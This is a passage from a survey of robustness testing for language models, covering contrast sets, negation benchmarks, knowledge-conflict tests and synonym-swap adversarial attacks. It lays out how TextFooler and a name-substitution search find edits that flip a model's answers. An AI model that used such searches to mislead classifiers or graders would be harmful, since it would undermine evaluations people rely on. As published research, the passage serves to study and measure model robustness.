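Contrast sets also have only "negative predictive power", as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. If a model fails a set, it makes mistakes near the original example. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable there, because an editor writes only a handful of the vast number of possible variants, and the model may fail on the rest.

### CondaQA and the word "not"

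The institute's next large test of this kind, *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), concerned negation. It has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negative expression. The dataset includes more than 200 such expressions, including "not", "nobody", "in the absence of" and the prefix "il-" in "illegal".

One passage concerns a musician named Parsons, whose house burned down in 1973. He lost nearly everything "with the exception of a guitar" and a prized Jaguar. Gill and colleagues illustrate the test with the question of whether Parsons could use his guitar after the fire. Crowdworkers made three edits to every passage:

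- A paraphrase edit words the negation differently, so Parsons still has his guitar.
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to. In the new version only the car survives, so the answer becomes no.
- An affirmative edit removes the negation. A passage in which the fire takes everything would also make the answer no.

A model is consistent on a question if it answers correctly for all four passages. Consistency is useful here because nearly all the answers are yes, no or don't know. A program that always gives the most common answer is right 47.8% of the time, but its consistency is only 1.4%. Five people checked each test question, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed, except for some "don't know" questions that they verified themselves.

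People reached 91.9% accuracy and 81.6% consistency. The best model, UnifiedQA-v2 with 3 billion parameters, was trained on the dataset and reached 73.3% and 42.2%. If its errors had been independent, its consistency would have been about 29%, so again the low score doesn't by itself show that the model behaves erratically.

Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that the model had answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers after a scope edit. The model was still right in 91.0% of cases where the edit left the right answer unchanged, but in only 63.2% of cases where the edit changed it, so its main weakness was undersensitivity.

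### Training on contrast sets

If models miss small changes because their training data contains few close comparisons, training on such comparisons should help. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) trained models on bundles of closely related questions instead of treating each question separately. On ROPES, their best method raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%.

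The gain didn't carry over to negation. When Johnson and Marasović tried the method on CondaQA with a 770-million-parameter model, consistency on scope edits was 42.9% with ordinary training and 40.3% with the new method alone. The best mixture of the two reached 43.4%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 56.1% to at most 58.7%.

Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, reports a larger gain. A small model with 14 million parameters scored 89.8% on SNLI and 74.9% on edited SNLI examples. After further training on a fifth of the edited examples, it scored 90.7% on the rest and 89.3% on SNLI. But a single program generated all the edits, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program, just as Jia and Liang's retrained network seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training for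 this reason.

Some of the automatic labels are also doubtful. In Petrov's example, friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" is labeled a contradiction. Many readers would call it neutral, since a mountain trail can run through a forest.

Another approach avoids training on edited examples. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained models to predict, from one sentence of a Wikipedia article, whether the next contains a negation. Words with a built-in negative, such as "unable", were the most useful negations. Training with them raised the CondaQA consistency of BERT-large, a model from 2018, from 2.2% to 6.7%, still far below the human 81.6%.

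### Contrast sets written by a language model

Expert editing is slow, so dataset builders have reason to use a language model instead. Gill and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for passages from CondaQA and DROP. Instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so the researchers had to break the task into steps, generate several candidates and filter them. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

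Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared the model's edits with the human originals. They accepted 77.4% of the model's paraphrase edits against 64.5% of the human ones, 64.5% of its scope edits against 61.3%, and 83.9% of its affirmative edits against 90.3%. Each rate is based on about thirty items. To be accepted, an edit also had to follow the dataset's guidelines, so the low human figures don't show that CondaQA's reference answers are wrong.

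The model-written sets were usually easier, even after the researchers removed invalid and ambiguous items. In DROP, each set consisted of a question and a version with an added reasoning step. GPT-4o answered both correctly in 34% of the human-written sets and 60% of the model-written ones. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, the figures were 60% and 76%.

The CondaQA results were mixed. The consistency of o3-mini rose from 41.9% on human-written sets to 52.3% on model-written ones, while that of Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 51.2% to 36.4%. Llama had the highest score of five models on the human-written sets and the lowest on the model-written ones. CondaQA had only 44 model-written sets, each counting for more than two percentage points, so the DROP result is more reliable. It suggests that a model can follow the rules for writing a contrast set and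 still produce a weak test.

### How recent models score

Gill and colleagues also ran two of these models on the original, human-written sets. The table compares the two models' results with those of the systems that the datasets' creators had tested.

| Consistency | System in the original paper | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP contrast sets | 39.0 | 53.5 | 35.5 | not tested |
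| CondaQA | 42.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 81.6 |

The small gains understate the progress, because the older systems were trained on the datasets, while the newer ones were given at most a few examples in their instructions. However, the CondaQA figures come from asking about all four versions of a passage in one conversation. In separate conversations, which are closer to the original test, o3-mini scored 40.3 and Llama 36.2. Both are also far behind the best models of late 2026.

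Gu and Chen (2026) gave newer models a simpler test in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 logic questions, each with four variants. One variant reverses the answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" The others keep the answer but reword the question, sometimes by adding a double negative or by turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

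| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Score on the answer-reversing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 98.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.1% |

The models did well on the edit that changes the answer. GPT-5.4-mini lost most of its points on reversed "if" sentences (72.4%) and double negatives (84.6%). These edits preserve the meaning, so its main failure was oversensitivity. Its score of 60.3% is also close to the 57% that independent errors would give, calculated by multiplying its scores on the four most common variants.

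Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length improved its consistency in some categories and reduced it in others. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on questions with stacked negatives, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The model replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and the test counted all of those replies as wrong. Part of the fall may reflect a dispute about logic, because "all unicorns are white" implies that some unicorn is white only if unicorns exist.

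Models handle negation worse when the answer isn't just yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or a similar word into questions from six datasets, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city except Madrid would be correct. The eight models tested repeated their original answer for 37% to 71% of the questions they had answered correctly without the negation. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

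Hardly anyone would ask such a question, and a person who saw it might take "not" for a typing error. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't make them natural. Still, their study of the models' inner workings points to a real weakness. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a likely alternative such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. Consistent with this, the open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, although a reader who dismissed "not" as a typing error would do the same.

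## Swapping words for synonyms, and whether the meaning survives

Gardner and colleagues edited by hand because they did not trust a program to change the right answer and know what the new one should be. Edits that keep the right answer look easier to automate, since replacing words with synonyms should not change it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that makes such replacements, and many later studies have reused it.

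In one example, TextFooler altered a sentence from an unfavourable film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A small neural network that had correctly classified the original as unfavourable classified the altered version as favourable. The new wording is milder, because "contrived" is a criticism and "engineered" usually isn't, but the sentence is still clearly unfavourable.

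### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler needs only a model's prediction for each text it submits and the model's confidence in that prediction, with no information about how the model works.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. It ranks the words by this effect and skips common function words such as "the" and "when".
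2. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word embeddings designed to bring synonyms together and keep antonyms apart.
3. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech. It tries the others in the text and drops any that make the new text too unlike the old one, according to a separate network that scores the similarity of two texts.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's prediction, the program picks the one that keeps the text most similar, and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

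The table shows what this did to BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five tests.

| Test | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDb film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| Sorting news by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
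| Detecting fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

In the three tests with longer texts, accuracy fell from over 90% to under 20% after the program changed about a tenth of the words. The result applies to models from 2019. The BERT model tested had 110 million parameters, and the researchers had trained it further for each task.

The result also depends on a long search, averaging 1,134 queries per IMDb review. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, accuracy on the film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%. Most successful edits to IMDb reviews misled only the model they targeted. Another network correctly classified 85.1% of the edited reviews that had misled BERT. An accuracy of 13.6% therefore means that most reviews have some nearby wording that BERT gets wrong, but we can infer little from it about how BERT would handle an ordinary rewording.

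### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers check 100 edited film-review sentences and 100 edited SNLI examples. The readers gave the edited text the same label as the original for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the SNLI examples. Some of the program's mistakes that the researchers listed were replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another, and replacing "kid" with "girl". The second swap is harmless in a film review but changes the right answer in SNLI, because a caption about a kid doesn't entail that the kid is a girl.

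Researchers usually check whether meaning survives by asking people if the two sentences are similar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that people may say yes because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. One edit turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT reasonably switched from favourable to unfavourable, but TextFooler counted this as a success.

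Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of the program. They used human ratings to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for a pair of words and 0.98 for a pair of texts, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also added a grammar checker.

| BERT's results | Predictions changed, original program | Predictions changed, strict program | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
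|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

A high threshold for word similarity excludes good synonyms as well as bad ones, so the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% doesn't prove that most of the original edits were invalid. When the researchers removed this threshold and kept the other two checks, the rate rose to 52.9% for film-review sentences and 87.1% for IMDb. BERT's apparent robustness therefore depends heavily on what counts as a synonym. Some edits still caused errors under the strict rules. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as unfavourable, but its classification changed when "film" became "films".

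Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the edits from four such programs did not preserve meaning. The 92% agreement that Jin and colleagues found measures something different, because an edit can change what a sentence means without changing the right answer to the test.

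*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news story as a subtle edit. The Senate is only one chamber of Congress, so the edit changes the facts but not the story's topic. It is valid in a test that sorts news by topic, but would be invalid in one that asks which body took a vote. A low rating for preserved meaning therefore suggests that an edit may be invalid, but only a reader who answers the test question can determine whether it is.

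### Readers who answered the test question

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used such readers to filter a whole test. The researchers applied 14 editing methods, including TextFooler, to five tasks from GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests. Five trained crowdworkers answered each automatically edited example, apart from those with added distractions. The researchers kept the example only if at least four workers gave the reference answer.

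According to their summary, around 90% of the edits either changed the meaning or misled people as well as the model. But people were never shown most of these edits. The table shows what happened to 100 successful TextFooler edits to SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Outcome | Edits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A program dropped it because it didn't also mislead two other models | 63.6 |
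| A program dropped it because it changed more than 15% of the words | 11.1 |
| Fewer than four of the five readers agreed | 10.6 |
| The readers chose a different answer from the reference | 5.4 |
| Kept | 9.4 |

People saw about 25 of the 100 edits and rejected 16 of those, or 63%. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 57% and 78% of the TextFooler edits they saw. They rejected only 22% of the misspellings in SST-2.

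Even 63% probably overstates how many of TextFooler's edits are invalid. The workers classified 89.2% of unedited SST-2 sentences correctly. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would choose the right answer for only 91% of unedited sentences, so the rule would reject some perfectly good text. The first filter matters more. An edit that really reverses a review's verdict will change the prediction of every competent model, so keeping only edits that changed three models' predictions raises the share of invalid ones. (The limit on changed words probably has the opposite effect.)

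The same filter makes the scores on the finished test hard to interpret. BERT-large averaged 85.8 on the ordinary tasks and 33.7 on the edited ones, but the researchers had picked most of the edited examples because they misled BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. DeBERTa, which wasn't used to select examples, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. That drop is better evidence that valid edits can mislead models in general, though it doesn't show how often unselected edits would.

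*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is a larger study that did not require the edits it sampled to mislead several models. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews, some of which had been edited by nine word-swapping programs to mislead DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In the first part of the survey, each participant read five edited and five original reviews in random order, judged whether each was positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had altered it.

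| | Judged correctly | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Edited reviews, all nine programs | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Edited by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Edited by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Edited by CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to fill a gap in the sentence, which explains their poor results. Both "good" and "bad" fit the gap in "The film was ___", so a word that fits can easily reverse the verdict. TextFooler starts from a list of supposed synonyms, and its result was not significantly below that of the original texts. Its edits often looked odd, but they rarely changed people's verdicts on a review.

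The share of invalid edits isn't simply the 28% that people misjudged, because they also misjudged 11% of the originals. Suppose that an invalid edit reverses the verdict and that people make mistakes at the same rate on all texts. If i is the invalid share, then

0.719 = 0.888 × (1 − i) + 0.112 × i

which gives i = 22% for the nine programs together. The same calculation gives 4% for TextFooler. If invalid edits instead leave the verdict unclear, so that people have to guess, both estimates roughly double.

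### How invalid edits inflate the failure rate

A small share of invalid edits can produce a large share of the apparent failures. Let i again be the invalid share, f the rate at which a model wrongly changes its answer after a valid edit, and c the rate at which it changes its answer after an invalid one. If the test marks every change as a failure, then

apparent failure rate = (1 − i) × f + i × c

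Suppose that 10 out of 100 edits to correctly classified texts are invalid, because they change the meaning enough to change the correct answer. If a model wrongly changes its answer after 5% of the 90 valid edits, and rightly changes it after 90% of the 10 invalid ones, there are 4.5 real failures and 9 false ones. The apparent failure rate is 13.5%, although the real rate is 5%. A model that was worse at detecting changes in meaning would change its answer after fewer of the invalid edits, and so get a better score.

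A program that searches for failures adds to the distortion. It tries one swap after another until the model's prediction changes, and swaps that don't preserve the meaning are the most likely to change it.

These estimates reduce TextFooler's 86.6% success rate against BERT on film-review sentences by very different amounts. If 4% of the successful edits were invalid, about 83% of the sentences would still have a valid edit that misleads BERT. If 63% were invalid, about 32% would. The strict program found such an edit for only 10.6% of the sentences, but BERT was brittle even by that standard.

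### Proving that no allowed swap changes the answer

A search can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had devised AddSent, sought such a proof with colleagues in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan et al., 2019). They gave each word in a text a fixed list of permitted substitutes and asked whether a model's answer would stay the same under every combination.

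Even a short sentence has many combinations. Take "The clever plot saves a dull film", and suppose the lists allow these choices:

- clever, smart or ingenious
- plot or story
- saves or rescues
- dull, boring, tedious or dreary
- film or movie

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 versions. The researchers allowed up to eight substitutes for a word, which gives nine choices including the original. Five words with nine choices each would give 9⁵ = 59,049 versions. A typical IMDb review has about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test one at a time.

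Interval bounds avoid the need to test all 96 versions separately. For example, a very simple model might add up a score for each word and classify a review as favourable if the total is above zero. Suppose the choices for "clever" score between 2 and 4, the choices for "saves" between 1 and 2, the choices for "dull" between −2 and −1, and all other words score 0. Adding the lowest scores gives the lowest possible total, 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the model classifies every version as favourable.

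A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the permitted words. It then works through the network one operation at a time, using the limits on each operation's inputs to calculate the lowest and highest possible results. If every output within the final limits gives the right answer, the review is certified, which means no permitted combination of words can change the answer.

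The limits are cautious because they include mixtures of numbers that belong to no actual word, and this slack can grow with each operation. A model may therefore be robust on a review that the method fails to certify. The share of reviews that the model gets right under every combination of swaps is at least the share certified, and at most the model's accuracy after a search for damaging swaps. To make the limits tighter, Jia and colleagues trained their networks to reduce both the ordinary error and the worst error that the limits allowed.

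| Training of a small network on IMDb | Right after a search for damaging swaps | Certified right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly swapped copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure for the last network lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours. But accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and accuracy on SNLI fell from 83% to 79%.

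The guarantee covers only the words on the lists. It doesn't apply if someone uses a synonym that the lists leave out, adds or deletes a word, or rearranges the sentence. If a list wrongly includes a word with a different meaning, the training teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters, which is called undersensitivity.

Repeatedly replacing a word with a near neighbour in an embedding can lead to its opposite. Jia and colleagues considered treating all linked neighbours as a single word, but 19,122 of 50,000 words would have merged into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore let a program replace each word only once and based the allowed substitutes on the original sentence.

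A model can also be certified without understanding the text. A model that calls every review favourable can't be misled by any synonym, so all its correct answers would be certified. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that two networks gave the same answer to every document after extra training meant to improve certification. Certified scores therefore need to be reported alongside ordinary accuracy.

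Interval bounds also work badly on larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them useless for BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews.

Random sampling is more practical for large models. The model answers many copies of a text, each with randomly chosen synonyms, and the most common answer becomes the final one. If its lead is wide enough, a statistical argument shows with high confidence that no permitted set of swaps could change the final answer. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts this approach to large language models. The guarantee doesn't apply when a user asks the model only once.

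### Recent models as targets and as judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models on a current use, choosing the better of two long answers to a question. TextFooler's synonym swaps changed the prediction of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, in 15.6% of cases, and a program that misspells words did so in 25%. The paper then tested larger models on the same edited texts. The misspelled versions lowered performance by 9–10%, and the paper concluded that such models cope better with synonyms than with misspellings. Because the edits were made to fool ModernBERT, the experiment doesn't show how larger models would handle edits aimed at them.

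*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found the opposite ranking. When a language model graded students' answers, synonym swaps made its grades less reliable than typing errors did. But the researchers noticed that the grader sometimes marked an answer wrong because the swap had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. Replacing "mass" with "weight" in a physics answer, for example, would introduce a mistake, and a grader should deduct marks for it. The drop in reliability may therefore be due more to bad synonyms than to the grader being too sensitive to wording.

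Researchers now often screen edits with a language model, which can consider the whole sentence, unlike a list of neighbouring words. *Conceptizer* (2026) instructs gpt-oss-120b to keep only synonyms that fit the sense a word has in its sentence, which should exclude "testify" for "shows". A lenient judge could still seem reliable if the texts it approved had hardly changed. To guard against this, *perturber* (2026) reports the judge's verdicts on 313 pairs of texts together with the number of characters each edit changed.

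The judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used edits meant to preserve meaning to draw false statements from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two people checked 150 of the judge's verdicts. The judge's agreement with them on whether an edit preserved the meaning was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.63. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge's rating exactly matched the rounded average of three people's ratings in 83.3% of cases.

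Some invalid edits still pass screening. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), a language model screened word swaps in reasoning questions, and people then checked 50 questions from each of three datasets. They found the meaning substantially intact in 98% and 94% of the questions from two sets of maths problems, but in only 88% of those from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. Suppose the right answer had changed in all of the remaining 12%, and that a model changes its answer on 90% of invalid edits, as before. By the same formula, a model with a real failure rate of 5% could then appear to fail 15% of the time.

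## Changed facts that the model fails to notice

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that alters a question so that the passage should no longer answer it, and looks for versions to which the model still gives the old answer. TextFooler looks for the opposite error, where the model changes its answer to a text whose meaning should have stayed the same.

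One passage in SQuAD 2.0 describes a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, a French fort that the Spanish then renamed San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT-large answered San Mateo with a probability of 98%. A program then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", and BERT-large again answered San Mateo, with a probability of 99%.

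### How the search works

1. The program finds a name in the question and identifies its type, such as a person or a country.
2. It draws up to 256 other names of that type at random from a collection taken from Wikipedia, and tries each one in the question.
3. If any new question gets the old answer with a higher probability than the original question did, the search has succeeded and stops.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the five most promising questions and makes another replacement in each, up to a limit of six rounds.

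The third step is deliberately strict. It ignores questions for which the model kept its answer but became less confident.

BERT-large was trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes thousands of unanswerable questions, so it could decline to answer. The search still succeeded on 54.7% of the questions. Against the smaller BERT-base, the search succeeded on 37.3% of questions in NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. A much shorter search, with one replacement and 32 names to choose from, succeeded on 34% of questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 70% in the original SQuAD, where a model cannot decline to answer.

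Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 of the successful edited questions and judged 84 valid. One valid edit asks when Tuvalu, instead of the United States, withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. The others were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the same answer. If that rate holds for all the successful edits, the search found a valid edit that misled BERT for about 46% of questions. A variant that replaced ordinary words instead of names succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51% of the edits inspected were valid.

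These rates come from searching up to 7,680 versions of a question, so they don't measure how often BERT would miss a single random change.

### Training a model to notice

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences. Both add altered questions to the training data and teach the model to decline to answer them. The first picks the alterations at random, while the second uses the search to find ones that currently mislead the model.

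| BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 | Search succeeds | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random alterations | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With alterations found by the search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random alterations worked better and left the overall score unchanged, but the model lost almost five points on answerable questions. It had become more likely to decline to answer, which would reduce the search's success rate even if the model were no better at detecting changed facts.

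Other results suggest that the model's reading comprehension did improve. The defence worked equally well against names that the training had not used. It also raised BERT-large's score on Jia and Liang's AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3 F1. Every AddSent question has an answer, so declining to answer more often can't explain that gain. The defence's benefit carried over to a different kind of edit, unlike that of Jia and Liang's own retraining.

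In a further experiment, the researchers trained BERT-base on questions that ask for a number, using only passages that contained a single number. This allowed the model to take a shortcut and ignore the rest of the question. On passages with several numbers, it scored 48.0 F1. Adding altered questions to the training data raised the score to 58.9, still well below the 80.5 of a model trained on both kinds of passage.

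### Passages that contradict a model's memory

A general language model has memorised many facts, and may be able to answer a question about what happened to Fort Caroline without reading the passage. If someone changes that fact in the passage, the passage contradicts what the model memorised. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to create such conflicts automatically. Researchers now call the resulting test NQ-Swap, after Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches its questions come from.

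One of the questions is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. A program recognises the answer, Germany, as a place name. It picks another place at random from the answers in the dataset and replaces every mention of Germany in the passage with that place, in this case Taiwan. The reference answer is now Taiwan, so a model that still answers Germany has relied on its memory instead of the passage. Some models give a third answer, such as another country in the passage.

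Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with a memorisation ratio, calculated only on questions that the model answered correctly before the edit:

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Suppose a model answers 100 edited questions, giving the original answer to 15, the substitute to 45 and something else to 40. The ratio is 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. It leaves out the 40 other answers, although most of them are also failures.

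The researchers trained T5, a family of models from Google, on Natural Questions and then tested it. For questions whose answers had occurred in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion. Part of the cause was that a search program had chosen the training passages and some didn't contain the answer, so the models learned to answer from memory sometimes. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data cut one model's ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% and raised exact match on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0.

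Some of the edits are poor. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, they marked the reference answer in 91% of original passages but only 82% of edited ones. Swaps can also leave clues, since the rest of the passage still describes Germany. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such clues explain why models kept answering from memory in studies that swapped names, but followed false passages written from scratch about 96% of the time. The studies also used different models, so the clues may not be the whole explanation.

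Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that setup, all five models tested were more likely to keep their first answer if the subject was well known.

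*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a passage is less likely to change a model's answer about a fact that changes regularly than about one that never changes. But a model most needs an up-to-date passage for facts that change.

### FaithEval's false science passages

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write whole passages instead of swapping names. The benchmark's counterfactual task uses about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and asked GPT-4o for several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, GPT-4o wrote that wood is magnetic and described how early Scandinavian shipbuilders took advantage of this. The reference answer to that question is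 therefore that wood is magnetic.

GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of the questions without a passage, but gave the reference answer to 47.5% when shown the false passage. People gave the reference answer to 95% of a sample, so the passages usually make that answer clear.

Smaller models often scored higher. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 75.7% for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on what they have memorised, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%.

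In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the newest models so far: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open models. They used only questions that all five models answered correctly without a passage. On every dataset except FaithEval, the models followed the false passage in most cases. FaithEval counts the passage's answer as correct, so under its own scoring the five models together would get at most half of the selected FaithEval questions right.

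Luo and colleagues attribute this to FaithEval's claims being so plainly false that models easily resist them. The models more often accepted the study's own false passages, which concerned university-level psychology, economics and health. About a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and every model was much more likely to keep the true answer when it did. A low FaithEval score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model ignored the passage or noticed the changed fact and rejected it, which is the opposite of undersensitivity.

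### Pushing a model towards the passage

Several methods make a model rely more on the passage without retraining it. One of the best known, context-aware decoding, calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the passage and once without. It then scores each token y as

(1 + γ) log p(y | question and passage) − γ log p(y | question alone)

where γ sets the strength of the effect. Another NQ-Swap passage gives 1971 as the year of Ireland's independence, instead of 1922. Treat each year as a single token and suppose that, without the passage, a model gives 1922 a probability of 80% and 1971 a probability of 1%. With the passage, the figures are 50% and 40%, so 1922 is still ahead. If γ is 1, the formula ranks tokens by the square of the second probability divided by the first. That gives 0.5²/0.8, or about 0.3, for 1922 and 0.4²/0.01, or 16, for 1971, so the model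 now follows the passage.

The same subtraction can make a correct answer wrong. One unedited passage says that the longer of a women's basketball team's two longest winning streaks was 111 games. Qwen3-8B correctly gave the length of the longest streak as 111, but with context-aware decoding it answered "two". The method penalizes answers that the model would have given without the passage, even when the passage confirms them.

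In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback and proposed a way to avoid it. Their method first lets the model answer normally and keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements, using methods like context-aware decoding. It also rejects a replacement that matches the answer the model gives without the passage, if the passage favours a different one.

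The main comparison used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of Qwen3. NQ-Original consists of the NQ-Swap questions with their unedited passages. The last column averages the results on NQ-Original, SQuAD and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph.

| Average of six models | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | NQ-Original | All ordinary passages |
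|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 56.9 | 63.6 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Stricter instruction | 60.3 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Both together | 64.7 | 75.1 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Accept or Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 77.0 |

Swapping the names lowered the models' accuracy by 19.1 points. Some of that drop probably comes from bad edits, because people's accuracy also fell by 9 points in the check by Longpre and colleagues. The stricter instruction and context-aware decoding together reduced the gap between unedited and edited passages to 6.2 points, but about 40% of the reduction came from worse answers on the unedited passages.

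Accept or Repair improved both kinds of score but processed 1.71 times as many tokens. On ordinary passages, it changed only 4 of 24,639 correct answers to wrong ones, while context-aware decoding did so for 12.2% of them.

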